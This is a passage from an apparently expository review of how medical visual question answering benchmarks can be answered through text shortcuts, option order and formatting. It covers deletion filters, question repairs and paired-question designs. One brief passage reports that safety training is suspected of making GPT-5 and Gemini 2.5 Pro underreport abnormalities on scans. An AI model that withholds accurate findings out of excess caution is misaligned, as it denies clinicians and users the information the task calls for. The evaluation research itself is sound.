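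The prompt and the method of choosing an answer can greatly change a model's accuracy and how much it appears to depend on option position. When Sadanandan and Behzadan simply asked MedGemma-4B for an answer, it got 47.6% of the MedMCQA questions right. Adding three worked examples lowered this to 35.7% and raised their measure of position bias, the gap between how often the model chooses each position and how often that position is correct, from 0.14 to 0.47. (Their formula can't give a value as high as 0.47 unless one position is almost never correct, so the scale is uncertain.) When they instead took the option letter with the highest likelihood, accuracy rose to 51.8% and the bias measure fell to 0.01.

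Their results are also hard to reconcile. A loss of 27.4 points from 47.6% would leave MedGemma at about 20%, below the chance rate of 25%. But when the researchers ran 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders to take a majority vote, the average accuracy was 45.1%, and the answers agreed across orders 70% of the time. A fixed preference for one position couldn't push accuracy below chance if the correct answers are spread fairly evenly, since always choosing A would still score about 25%. Something besides the order, such as the prompt or the program that extracts the answers, probably differed between the two experiments.

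Even the punctuation around the answer letters can change a score. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, gave seven VLMs non-medical image questions in 48 formats, such as "A." or "(a)", while controlling for option order. On one benchmark, LLaVA-OV's accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between two formats. Part of the cause is how software splits text into pieces before a model reads it. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A never appears by itself, although the model has to answer with it. Gemma-3's accuracy varied least, and its software always kept the letters separate.

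Xu, Gao and colleagues reordered the options to check for contamination. A model that has memorized "the answer to this question is C" will answer incorrectly when the correct option moves to A. Reordering does not detect a model that has memorized the text of the answer. By this test, GPT-4o-mini's losses of 27 to 45 points would mean that it had memorized many answer letters.

GPT-4o-mini isn't this sensitive to order in general. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had it judge whether two sentences mean the same, which of two answers people prefer, and which passage is most relevant to a query. Reordering the items lowered its F1 score (0 to 1) by at most 0.07. This is consistent with the model having memorized answer letters, which would affect only public exam questions. But a scoring mistake, such as an answer key that doesn't move with the options, would also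 cause a large drop. Checking whether the model kept its old letter or followed the option's text would distinguish between these explanations.

Memory could also partly explain Gu and colleagues' results, since the NEJM quiz is public. Without the images, every model they tested lost accuracy when the answer options were reordered, although the correct answers were spread evenly over the positions. GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7 fewer and OpenAI's o3 11 fewer. With the images, however, GPT-5 answered 8 more correctly after reordering. The researchers say this gain may be random variation, and losses of about the same size could be partly random too.

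Some benchmarks give credit only if a model answers correctly in every order of the answer options. *TCM-5CEval* (2025), a text-only test of traditional Chinese medicine, used five orders, and every model scored lower than it did with one. GPT-4o fell from 49.2% to 29.8% on one set of questions. Guessing could explain most of this fall, even if GPT-4o doesn't favor any position. If the questions have four options, a model that knows 32% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 49% with one order but only about 32% with five, because it almost never guesses right five times in a row. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 78.7% to 47.0% on another set is too large for guessing alone to explain, because the same calculation gives about 72% with five orders.

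### Editing one cue at a time

Shuffling the options doesn't remove cues in their wording, so researchers have to edit the options themselves. The correct option may be the longest, a wrong option may not fit the grammar of the question, or wrong options may be implausible or contain words such as "always". Students who notice these flaws can answer correctly without the knowledge being tested, which is an old problem in exams. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) reviewed the guidelines for writing multiple-choice questions. Downing (2005) studied the effects of flawed questions in medical school exams, and Tarrant and Ware (2008) did so for high-stakes nursing exams. A model can learn these patterns from hundreds of thousands of questions, far more than a student sees.

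Wang and colleagues drew on this research when they tested shortcuts in six medical benchmarks. They used matched repairs, minimal edits that remove one suspected cue from a question without changing its correct answer. In an invented example, the options are asthma, sarcoidosis, pneumonia, and the correct answer, "pulmonary embolism with infarction of the right lower lobe". A repair could extend "pneumonia" to "pneumonia with an abscess in the right lower lobe". GPT-5.4 proposed the edits, and 17 model configurations answered the original and edited versions 20 times each.

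| Cue removed | Question pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is longer or more specific than the others | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the correct option gives a location, direction, range or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options stand out through words such as "never", "only" or "all" | 101 | −3.50 points |

After the length repairs, the models chose the edited distractor 9.47 points more often, the untouched distractors 2.87 points less often, and the correct option about 6.6 points less often. If the edits had made the questions harder in some general way, the new errors should have spread over all the wrong options. Instead, they went to the edited distractor.

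This shows that the models respond to length, but the drop of 6.58 points could overstate how much the original cue had helped, because extending a distractor removes a cue to the right answer and may also add a cue to a wrong one. Wang and colleagues examined this problem for the location cues. In 46 pairs where only distractors had changed, the models chose the edited distractor 2.63 points more often and the untouched ones 0.69 points less often, which implies that accuracy fell by only about two points. When the researchers excluded the pairs in which the edited distractor had become the longest option, the difference between edited and untouched distractors was still 2.70 points.

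Some repairs may have damaged the question. Experts reviewed 150 repairs and judged 142 medically valid. Even if every model answered the other 5% wrongly as a result, this could explain at most about five points of the lost accuracy, and probably much less.

The repairs have a small effect on the score for a whole benchmark. A loss of 6.58 points on 306 questions is about 20 correct answers. All three kinds of repair together removed about 28 correct answers, which lowers the score on the full set of 7,706 questions by about 0.4 points. The options-only runs showed that the options contain more information than the repairs removed. The team repaired only questions that it could edit safely, and some cues don't depend on length or phrasing, such as when the correct diagnosis is the one that has the most in common with the others.

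Wang and colleagues also erased arrows, circles and similar marks from the images in 200 questions. Accuracy fell by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B and 3.55 points for GPT-5.4-mini, while some other models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy. In another 302 questions, they removed or neutralized background details about the patient, such as travel, occupation or housing. MedGemma-27B often mentioned these details, but its right answers seldom became wrong without them. GPT-5.4's right answers became wrong more often. A model's mention of a cue is therefore weak evidence that its answer depended on that cue.

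### Replacing the wrong options

Gu and colleagues changed whole options instead of phrases. They first showed that text matters more in some quizzes than in others. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM Image Challenge, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge. On the 175 NEJM questions that require the image, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer.

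Many of these 175 questions ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so the options are a likely source of the correct answers beyond chance. The researchers replaced one to four distractors with options from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the chance rate. Its above-chance score had depended on the original set of options, either because the set contains a cue or because GPT-5 had seen the set before.

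When the images were included, replacing distractors with ones unrelated to the picture raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. A rough idea of what the picture showed was enough to rule out the new distractors. A benchmark score can therefore rise by almost 25 points without the model getting any better at reading images.

Gu and colleagues also replaced a single distractor with the word "Unknown". Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, and they conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a weak distractor, not as a way to abstain. The gain is consistent with this, since ruling out one of five options raises a guesser's accuracy from 20% to 25%.

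Harder distractors lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues had a language model write new distractors for text-only questions, using a database of medical relationships to find conditions that were related to the question but wrong. DeepSeek V3's average accuracy across six question sets fell from 67.0% to 56.9%.

*Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Wu, Kim and Wu, 2024) tested models on 1,000 questions from PMC-VQA, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, with the correct option replaced by "None of the above". A model that reads the image properly should reject the other options. GPT-4 Turbo with vision got 44.4% right, LLaVA-v1.5-7B 30.4% and LLaVA-v1.5-13B 8.7%. The larger LLaVA model nearly always chose a wrong option, much as SlideChat did in a similar test on pathology slides.

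A question whose correct answer is "None of the above" is harder than an ordinary question, even for someone who can read the image. A doctor may recognize the right diagnosis when it is listed without being able to exclude every other one. Models may also be biased against choosing "None of the above", and Wang and colleagues screened for such options among other possible cues.

The scores of the older medical models provide almost no evidence of how well they read images. Wu, Kim and Wu let each model write only one token, a word or part of a word, and marked any reply that was not an option letter as wrong. LLaVA-Med usually began a sentence instead, in one example with "The", so 981 of its 1,000 replies were marked wrong for this reason.

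The instructions also had a large effect. The team also tested LLaVA-v1.5-13B on nonsensical questions and on questions with unrelated images, for which the correct option was "I do not know". The model's average over these two tests and the "None of the above" test was 24.4% when the prompt asked only for an option letter, and 55.4% when the prompt also included an instruction not to share false information if it didn't know the answer. The added instruction points towards "I do not know", which probably explains why the model did so well on the first two tests and so badly on "None of the above".

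### Rewording the question

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested small changes to the wording of questions with images. They used four small VLMs, two trained for medicine, and four tasks with 100 images each, half showing the disease and half not. They gave every model each image with six versions of the question, with and without an instruction to answer in one word.

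On chest X-rays, MedGemma's accuracy was 56% when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and 75% when the order was reversed. The table shows how many of the 100 X-rays each model classified as pneumonia, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. The correct number is 50.

| Question | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia | 6 (56% accurate) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
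| A) No Pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 25 (75%) | About 67 (60%) | 0 (50%) |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 22 (72%) | 38 (64%) | 100 (50%) |

MedGemma judged all 50 healthy X-rays correctly each time, but the wording changed how readily it reported pneumonia. The results look more like a shifting threshold than a failure to see the X-rays. LLaVA always chose B in the first version and chose it about two thirds of the time in the second, which suggests a preference for B. LLaVA-Med went from never reporting pneumonia to always reporting it, but its accuracy was the same for all three versions, so accuracy alone would make it look like the most stable of the three models.

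Wording also affects whether a model answers at all. Gemma, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma, gave no clear answer for 84 of the 100 X-rays when asked only whether the image contains pneumonia. This fell to 45 when the question listed signs to look for, and to 6 or fewer when it offered two options. Across the four tasks, LLaVA gave no clear answer 72% of the time unless it was instructed to use one word, in which case it always answered clearly. Published scores for these models therefore depend heavily on wording choices that have no medical significance.

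These rewordings added or removed little information about the answer. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses frames from videos of gallbladder operations, removes words that reveal the answer. An original question might ask what action the bipolar is performing. A bipolar instrument seals tissue with an electric current, so its name nearly gives away the answer. The reworded question asks about "the tool" and identifies it by a box, an arrow, its place in the picture, or a description such as the tool in the operator's right hand. The frame and the correct answer stay the same.

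The researchers trained five VLMs on the original questions and tested them on both versions. Every model was less accurate on the reworded questions, by 3.70 points (PaliGemma2) to 8.00 points (LLaVA-OneVision). The accuracy of the four models tested without this training changed by −3.44 to +1.15 points, but they already answered few of the questions correctly.

They then ran the trained LLaVA-OneVision on the original questions without the frames. The table gives its F1 scores.

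| Question about | Original wording, with frame | Original wording, no frame | Names removed, with frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| The structure that the tool is acting on | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

On questions about the action, the model did much better with the instrument's name and no frame than with the frame and no name. The opposite was true for questions that depend on where structures lie relative to one another, with an F1 of 20.3 for the reworded version with the frame and 11.1 for the original without it.

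The drop from 79.4 to 29.7 overstates the size of the shortcut. The reworded question is harder because the model first has to recognize the instrument. It was also new to models trained only on the original wording, and the largest losses came with boxes and arrows. Models trained on both versions might lose less. Neither problem affects the strong score without the frame, because those questions were exactly like the ones the model had trained on.

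## Filtering, repairing and rebuilding benchmark questions

Researchers who find shortcuts in a benchmark can delete the affected questions, edit them, or write new ones that a model can't answer from the text alone. Deleting takes the least work because it only requires testing models without the images, but which questions are deleted depends heavily on the models used.

### Deleting what models answer without the image

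Asadi and colleagues call their deletion method B-Clean. It starts with a set of models to compare:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark without the images, and record which questions it gets right.
2. Delete every question that at least one model got right.
3. As an optional step, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted questions, and delete whatever else it answers correctly.
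4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

The researchers skipped the optional step and applied the rest to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows the models' accuracy with the images before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
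| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

These drops don't measure how much of the original scores came from the text, because a question that no model can answer from its text may also be harder in other ways. For example, it may concern a rare disease.

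Asadi and colleagues point out that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, and only second place changed. GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and fell behind it on MMMU-Pro. In the new rankings it leads by about 10 questions on MedXpertQA-MM and trails by about 5 on MMMU-Pro, so chance could explain either order. Chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.1 losing its earlier eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro.

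### How many questions the rule deletes by luck

B-Clean deletes a question if any of the compared models answers it correctly without the image, even by luck. If three models guess at random among five options, each is wrong with probability 0.8, and all three are wrong with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. B-Clean would therefore delete 48.8% of the questions even if their text contained no clues. This share grows with each model added to the comparison.

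| Models guessing at random | Yes/no questions deleted | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 57.8% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 76.3% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94.4% | 89.3% |

Asadi and colleagues warn that a high deletion rate doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is poor. They attribute the deletions to leaked questions, disease prevalence and hidden patterns in the questions. They don't list lucky guesses, although luck alone could produce about two thirds of the deletions on MedXpertQA-MM.

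The three models did much better than random guessing without the images, so the text must have helped them. If the text completely revealed the answers to some questions, all three models would tend to get those questions right. On MicroVQA, their correct answers overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The models' accuracies without the images were 44%, 45% and 32%. If their correct answers were unrelated, at least one model would be right on 79% of the questions, and the actual figure was 77%. Many MicroVQA questions therefore seem to have given the models a small advantage, perhaps through one or two implausible options, while few revealed the whole answer. The overlap was larger on MedXpertQA-MM, where the expected figure was 82% and the actual figure was 74%.

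A stricter rule would delete fewer questions that the models had merely guessed correctly. Deleting only the questions that at least two of the three models got right would remove about 10% of five-option questions by chance, much like the screen that Zhang and colleagues used for PMC-VQA. This rule would also miss more of the questions that only one model can answer from the text.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the B-Clean rule with two open-weight models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout) and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). They used 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, about half of them medical. For 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one model was right without the image. If all five had guessed at random, the expected share would have been 69.9%. On yes/no questions, the figures were 86.2% and 96.9%. The rule would therefore have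 deleted fewer questions than if the models had guessed at random. The table gives the results for the medical sets. The expected share leaves out open-ended questions, which a random guess almost never gets right.

| Benchmark | Questions | Deleted by the rule | Expected from guessing | Average accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 451 | 61% | 54% | 31% |
| PathVQA | 500 | 46% | 49% | 28% |
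| MedXpertQA-MM | 500 | 61% | 67% | 41% |
| MicroVQA | 500 | 74% | 71% | 57% |
| ReXVQA | 500 | 83% | 76% | 61% |

On MedXpertQA-MM, the five models averaged 41% without the images, about twice the chance rate, but the rule deleted fewer questions than it would have if they had guessed at random. One reason is that models don't always guess. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of all the questions when the image was missing. Models trained on similar text probably also favor the same options, so together they answer fewer different questions correctly than five independent guessers would.

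Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the deletion counts for yes/no and multiple-choice questions are not very informative. They consider the average accuracy without images and the count for open-ended questions more meaningful. The rule flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, but most of these are about documents and signs. In VQA-RAD, the rule flagged 276 of the 451 questions. Only 251 are yes/no questions, so at least 25 of the 200 open-ended questions must each have been answered by at least one model without the image.

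### What the remaining questions are like

Deleting questions can leave a benchmark with a language prior that is just as strong but reversed. In the earlier worked example, 60 questions are about whether an abnormality is present and 40 are about whether an organ is enlarged. A model without the images gets 76 right by answering "no" to the first kind and "yes" to the second. B-Clean deletes those 76, which leaves 12 abnormality questions whose answer is "yes" and 12 size questions whose answer is "no". The old strategy now scores 0%, but a model that gives the opposite answers scores 100%, still without the images.

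Real benchmarks are less extreme, but B-Clean still tends to keep questions whose text points the tested models toward a wrong answer. A model that sensibly combines the text with the image will do worse on them than on typical cases. This may be why GPT-5.1, even with the images, scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% chance rate, so the low score doesn't show that the model can't read microscope slides.

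Asadi and colleagues say that scores after B-Clean are not absolute measures and shouldn't be compared with those of models that weren't used to choose which questions to delete. The three models they tested scored zero without images on the remaining questions because B-Clean had removed every question that any of them answered correctly that way. A fourth model would have an advantage because the questions that it alone can answer from the text would still be there.

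Even for the three models, the zero accuracy without images holds only for one run. The models chose their words partly at random, so a second run would probably produce some correct answers on the remaining questions. Running each model several times and deleting the questions it gets right more often than chance would make the result more stable.

B-Clean also can't detect shortcuts inside the image. If a scan has the diagnosis printed on it, or a chest tube reveals a collapsed lung, models fail without the image, so B-Clean keeps the question.

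### The MedQA-MM subset

Wang and colleagues started with 4,432 questions from MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the health and medicine part of MMMU. They checked that the images were available, scored each question for difficulty and for how much it depends on its image, removed or repaired questions with known cues, and excluded those in which a visible device gave away the answer. This left 1,000 questions, 22.6% of the original set.

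| What the models received | Accuracy on the 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Question and options | 5.21% |
| Options only | 12.33% |
| Image, question and options | 26.59% |
| Image and options | 28.47% |

Random guessing would score about 20% on two of the three sources and 26% on the third, but the models scored 5.21% without the images. Scores that far below chance arise when someone selects questions that these models, or similar ones, got wrong. The researchers' scores for difficulty and image dependence were presumably based on models' answers. If so, the 5.21% largely results from the selection, like the zero after B-Clean, and models that had no part in the selection would probably score higher.

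The selection also makes the image seem more useful than it is. Accuracy on the selected questions rises from 5.21% to 26.59% when the models get the image, a gain of 21 points, compared with 8.7 points on the full set of 7,706 questions. But a model that guessed again at random on receiving the image would reach about 20%. If every question had five options, a model that rejected the option the text favors and guessed among the other four would be right 23.7% of the time, only three points below the score with the image.

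Wang and colleagues call the subset "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from any one of the four scores. The models did slightly better with only the image and options than when they also had the question text. This is less surprising given that the selection favors questions whose text misleads models.

To see how often the question text misled the models, the researchers took 100 wrong answers each from GPT-5.4, MedGemma-27B and Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the text had overridden decisive evidence in the image in 32 of the 300 cases. A panel of two senior clinicians and a medically trained annotator reviewed 100 of the 300 and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 92.

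The same panel sorted another 70 errors by their main cause.

| Main cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Fault in the question or its data | 29 |
| Reasoning, or combining image and text | 21 |
| Understanding the image | 15 |
| Format or scoring of the reply | 3 |
| Shortcut or fixation on one cue | 2 |

The largest group, 41% of the errors, came from faulty questions. Selecting hard questions explains why faulty ones would accumulate. If the answer key is wrong, a model that reads the scan correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard. Models also fail on it without the image, so it seems to depend on the image.

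B-Clean would concentrate faulty questions in the same way. If 40 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM (2%) had a wrong answer key, most of them would survive the deletion and make up as much as 8% of the 514 remaining questions.

Wang and colleagues do not extend the 41% to the whole subset. If it held for all the errors, which make up 73% of the answers, about 30% of the questions would be faulty, and a perfect reader would score around 70%. With a sample of only 70, the estimated share of faulty questions ranges from roughly 22% to 39%. Differences between models on this subset are hard to interpret until someone has checked every question. Experts checked only samples of the edits, and Wang and colleagues say that each question needs validation before a public release.

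### The cost of repairs

Wang and colleagues argue that good medical questions are scarce, so it is better to edit a flawed question than to delete it when the edit is safe. Their matched repairs of answer options removed a cue, though not always completely, while preserving the medical content. Experts judged that 91 of 150 repairs reduced the cue, 57 partially reduced it, and 2 did not help.

Images are harder to edit. GPT-5.4-mini first flagged 2,605 questions whose images might contain arrows, circles or other added marks, and GPT-5.4 narrowed these to 856 in which a mark pointed to the finding the question was about. The researchers tried to repair 370 of them. An image model produced five versions of the marked area for each question. A judge model then checked whether the mark was gone, the anatomy was intact and no new flaw had appeared, and only 200 of the 370 questions passed.

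Text printed in the image was even harder to fix. The researchers found 65 questions in which such text revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. Only 15 could be edited without damaging the image or redesigning the question, and 14 of those edits passed the automatic checks. The researchers recommend removing the rest or writing new questions.

### Pairing each question with its opposite

New questions can be designed so that a shortcut doesn't work. In *Worse than Random?* (2024), Yan, He and colleagues built ProbMed, a benchmark that pairs questions whose correct answer is "yes" with questions about the same image whose correct answer is "no". For example, if a brain scan shows a lesion in the right temporal lobe, one question asks about a lesion there and the other asks about a lesion in the right thalamus. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

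The benchmark has 57,132 questions on 6,303 images. Most of the images are from MedICaT, a collection of figures from biomedical articles, and the rest are from ChestX-ray14, a set of chest X-rays with disease labels. GPT-4 extracted the findings and their locations from the MedICaT captions. For ChestX-ray14, a program worked out the locations from boxes drawn on the images. A program then generated the questions, choosing a wrong organ, imaging type, finding or position at random for each "no" question. Two medical reviewers checked 1,090 questions and found 97.79% of them accurate.

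The researchers first tested the idea on VQA-RAD, where medical experts wrote opposites for 118 test questions whose answer is "yes". The table gives the number of pairs for four models, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Single questions correct (of 236) | Both correct | One correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 | 65 | 35 | 18 |
| RadFM | 160 | 46 | 68 | 4 |
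| Gemini Pro | 149 | 53 | 43 | 22 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1 | 102 | 4 | 94 | 20 |
| Random guessing (expected) | 118 | 29.5 | 59 | 29.5 |

RadFM, a medical VLM, is nearly as accurate as GPT-4o on single questions but gets far fewer pairs right. RadFM was right on exactly one question in 68 pairs and LLaVA-Med-v1 in 94, which usually means that the model gave the same answer to both questions. Accuracy on single questions doesn't reveal this because a model that always answers "yes" gets half of them right.

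On ProbMed, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.31% on single questions to 55.60% on pairs, and LLaVA-Med-v1.5's fell from 68.41% to 40.19%. Part of any such drop is expected, because a model must answer both questions in a pair correctly. If its errors were spread at random, a model that gets 76% of single questions right would get about 58% of pairs right (0.76 × 0.76).

Yan and colleagues conclude that even the best models do worse than random guessing on specialized questions. GPT-4o scored 29.30% on questions about findings and 24.06% on questions about positions, while random guessing would score 35.67% and 36.48%. It scored 55.60% overall, compared with 32.13% for guessing, because it did well at identifying the organ and the type of image.

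The detailed results show that the models have some relevant ability, though the phrase "worse than random" suggests they have none. On brain CT scans, GPT-4o answered 68.8% of the single questions about findings correctly, well above 50%, but it scored 35.9% under the strict rule, about the same as guessing. It evidently got some information from the scans, and the strict rule penalized its one-sided errors. Gemini Pro's errors on position were also mostly one-sided. In 77% of them, it accepted a position the researchers had made up.

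The scoring rule in *Worse than Random?* is not entirely clear. In the 2024 version, an image counts as correct for a type of question only if the model gets every question of that type right, so an image with three findings requires six correct answers. The published version (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes averaging over an image's pairs instead, but reports the same scores. The two rules have different chance rates when an image has several findings, so the comparison with guessing depends on which one the researchers used.

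Pairing also doesn't stop a model from using the text, because the two questions name different findings. If the true findings are mostly common and the program picks the false ones evenly from a long list with many rare findings, a model could get many pairs right without the image by answering "yes" to common findings and "no" to rare ones. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers over the whole benchmark doesn't prevent this, just as it didn't for everyday photographs. Testing a model on the text alone, preferably after training it on some of the pairs, would show whether this weakness matters in practice.

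### Pairing images that models confuse

*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind VQA v2 to medicine. The two questions in each pair have the same wording and the same two options, but different images and different correct answers. A model that relies on the text alone will therefore answer both questions the same way and get exactly one right.

The researchers looked for pairs of images that are easy for a person to tell apart but hard for a model. They took about 80,000 captioned radiology images from the ROCO collection and compared random pairs using two image encoders: BiomedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 for BiomedCLIP and at most 0.75 for DINOv2. The images in such a pair look different, but BiomedCLIP represents them in nearly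 the same way, so a vision-language model with a similar encoder may not receive the information it needs to tell them apart.

GPT-4 then read the two captions and wrote a two-option question whose answer differs between the images. A radiologist scored every question from 1 to 10, kept a pair only if both questions scored at least 5, and corrected the wording. The final benchmark has 352 questions, or 176 pairs.

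Set accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model gets both questions right. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always gives the same answer to both questions scores 0%. The confusion score is the share of pairs for which the model chooses the same option for both images.

| Model | Single questions correct | Set accuracy | Confusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.93% | 29.55% | 67.05% |
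| o1 | 57.95% | 21.59% | 72.99% |
| GPT-4o | 56.25% | 18.75% | 75.00% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.85% | 8.52% | 84.09% |
| LLaVA-Med | 49.72% | 1.14% | 95.92–100% |
| Random guessing | 50.00% | 25.00% | 50% |

Twelve of the 13 models scored below chance (25%) in set accuracy. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 4.6 points above chance, which is within the margin of error for 176 pairs. As with ProbMed, a score below chance doesn't mean that a model has less information than a guesser. GPT-4o gave different answers to the two images in 44 pairs, and got both questions right in 33 of these and both wrong in 11, whereas a guesser would split them evenly. Claude 3 Opus got both right in 15 pairs and both wrong in 12, which is little sign that it could tell the images apart.

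Of the benchmarks discussed here, MediConfusion gives the firmest guarantee against shortcuts in the text, since no clue in the wording can raise a model's score on single questions above 50%. It is less useful for estimating how well models read typical scans, because the researchers chose images that one encoder confuses. This would make the benchmark especially hard for models with a related encoder, though RadFM, which doesn't use an encoder of this kind, also did badly. The guarantee doesn't cover shortcuts within the images, such as scanner markings that happen to go with one of the answers.

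### Choosing wrong options from the same part of the body

*RadImageNet-VQA* uses the image collection that supplied 44% of OmniMedVQA, but turns the collection's labels into questions more carefully. OmniMedVQA's question about a kidney stone can be answered by recognizing the abdomen, because the wrong options belong to other parts of the body. In RadImageNet-VQA, the wrong options for a disease question are plausible diseases of the same body region.

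The question templates are also less predictable. Each kind of question has two to seven wordings, and yes/no questions about organs and diseases come in pairs, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". The test set has 9,000 questions on 1,000 CT and MRI images, and about 750,000 other images are available for training.

Models scored at the 25% chance rate on the multiple-choice questions without the images. With the images, they scored from 26.4% (LLaVA-Med) to 47.1% (InternVL3.5-14B) on questions about disease, and from 58.1% to 93.3% on the much easier questions about anatomy. The disease scores are more informative than the much higher scores on OmniMedVQA, because models can't answer many of the disease questions just by recognizing the part of the body.

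The RadImageNet-VQA paper concludes that its benchmark has no linguistic shortcuts, but its test covers only shortcuts that existing models can already use. The questions GPT-4o wrote for ReXVQA had patterns that a text-only model could learn from 100,000 examples, and RadImageNet-VQA has 6.75 million training questions. If the correct answers follow the frequency of diseases in the collection and the wrong options don't, a trained model could learn to pick whichever option is the most common disease. Training a text-only model on RadImageNet-VQA's training questions would be a stronger test.

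Scores on the paired yes/no questions about disease show why reporting the two answers separately is useful. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two columns.

| Model | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-32B | 46.4% | 88.8% | 67.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.2% | 77.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 68.3% | 61.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.9% | 27.8% | 56.9% |
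| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.1% | 21.4% | 49.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognized 78.1% of the diseases that were present, more than Lingshu-32B or GPT-5, but it also reported most of the absent ones, so its balanced accuracy was the same as that of guessing.

The question of whether a scan shows any abnormality has no such pair. The answer is "yes" for 71.9% of the images, so a model could get that score by always answering "yes". Only one of the 12 models, InternVL3.5-14B, did better, at 74.4%. GPT-5 scored 27.5%, about what it would get by always answering "no". The researchers suspect that safety training makes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to report abnormalities. Because most of the scans show an abnormality, these scores mostly reflect which answer a model tends to give.

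### Keeping questions out of training data

Rewriting questions doesn't help for long if the new ones end up in the next model's training data. Asadi and colleagues argue that this happens to every public benchmark and recommend benchmarks that are private or change regularly.

A private test set prevents a model from memorizing its questions, but the model can still learn how their author writes from public questions. Asadi and colleagues tested their text-only model on both the public and private test sets of ReXVQA. The model could learn enough from the public training questions to rank first, because GPT-4o had written all of the benchmark's questions. A private set therefore needs new questions from a different source, or at least a text-only model trained on the public questions as a control.

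Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from tallying its answers or looking for errors in its answer key, and the faults in the MedQA-MM subset show how much such checks can matter. Testing a commercial model still requires sending the questions to the company that runs it.

Another option is to write new questions about existing images. The medical models tested on MediConfusion had trained on the benchmark's images and captions, and Sepehri and colleagues suspect that the commercial models had too, but the models still did badly. Having seen the images helped little with new questions, at least for images that models confuse.

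B-Clean would delete a question if a model remembers the answer from the question's text alone, but would keep it if the model remembers the answer only when it sees the image. A model trained on VQA-RAD's official split might remember answers this second way.

### What to report alongside a score

Several of these researchers also propose changes to how papers report results. Asadi and colleagues want every evaluation to include a run without images, and consider the gain from adding the images more meaningful than accuracy. Wang and colleagues ask for four scores, one for each combination of inputs they tested. They also want benchmark releases to list the origin of each question, the text that models receive, suspected cues, edits, and whether an expert has checked the result. The pair scores in ProbMed and MediConfusion address the different problem of models that give the same answer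 whatever the input.

| Proposed figure | Useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding the image | Showing what the image adds to the text | Too small when text and image contain the same clue, too large after filtering |
| Scores for four combinations of inputs | Separating clues in the options from clues in the question | Models may decline or misunderstand incomplete questions |
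| Accuracy on pairs | Exposing a fixed preference for one answer | Can be below chance for a model that reads some images correctly |
| Separate scores for "yes" and "no" | Exposing the same preference without a strict rule | A model may still use clues in the wording |

The gain from the image is the easiest of these to report, but refusals distort it, just as they distort text-only scores. A model that refuses to answer without the image seems to gain more from it than a model that guesses.

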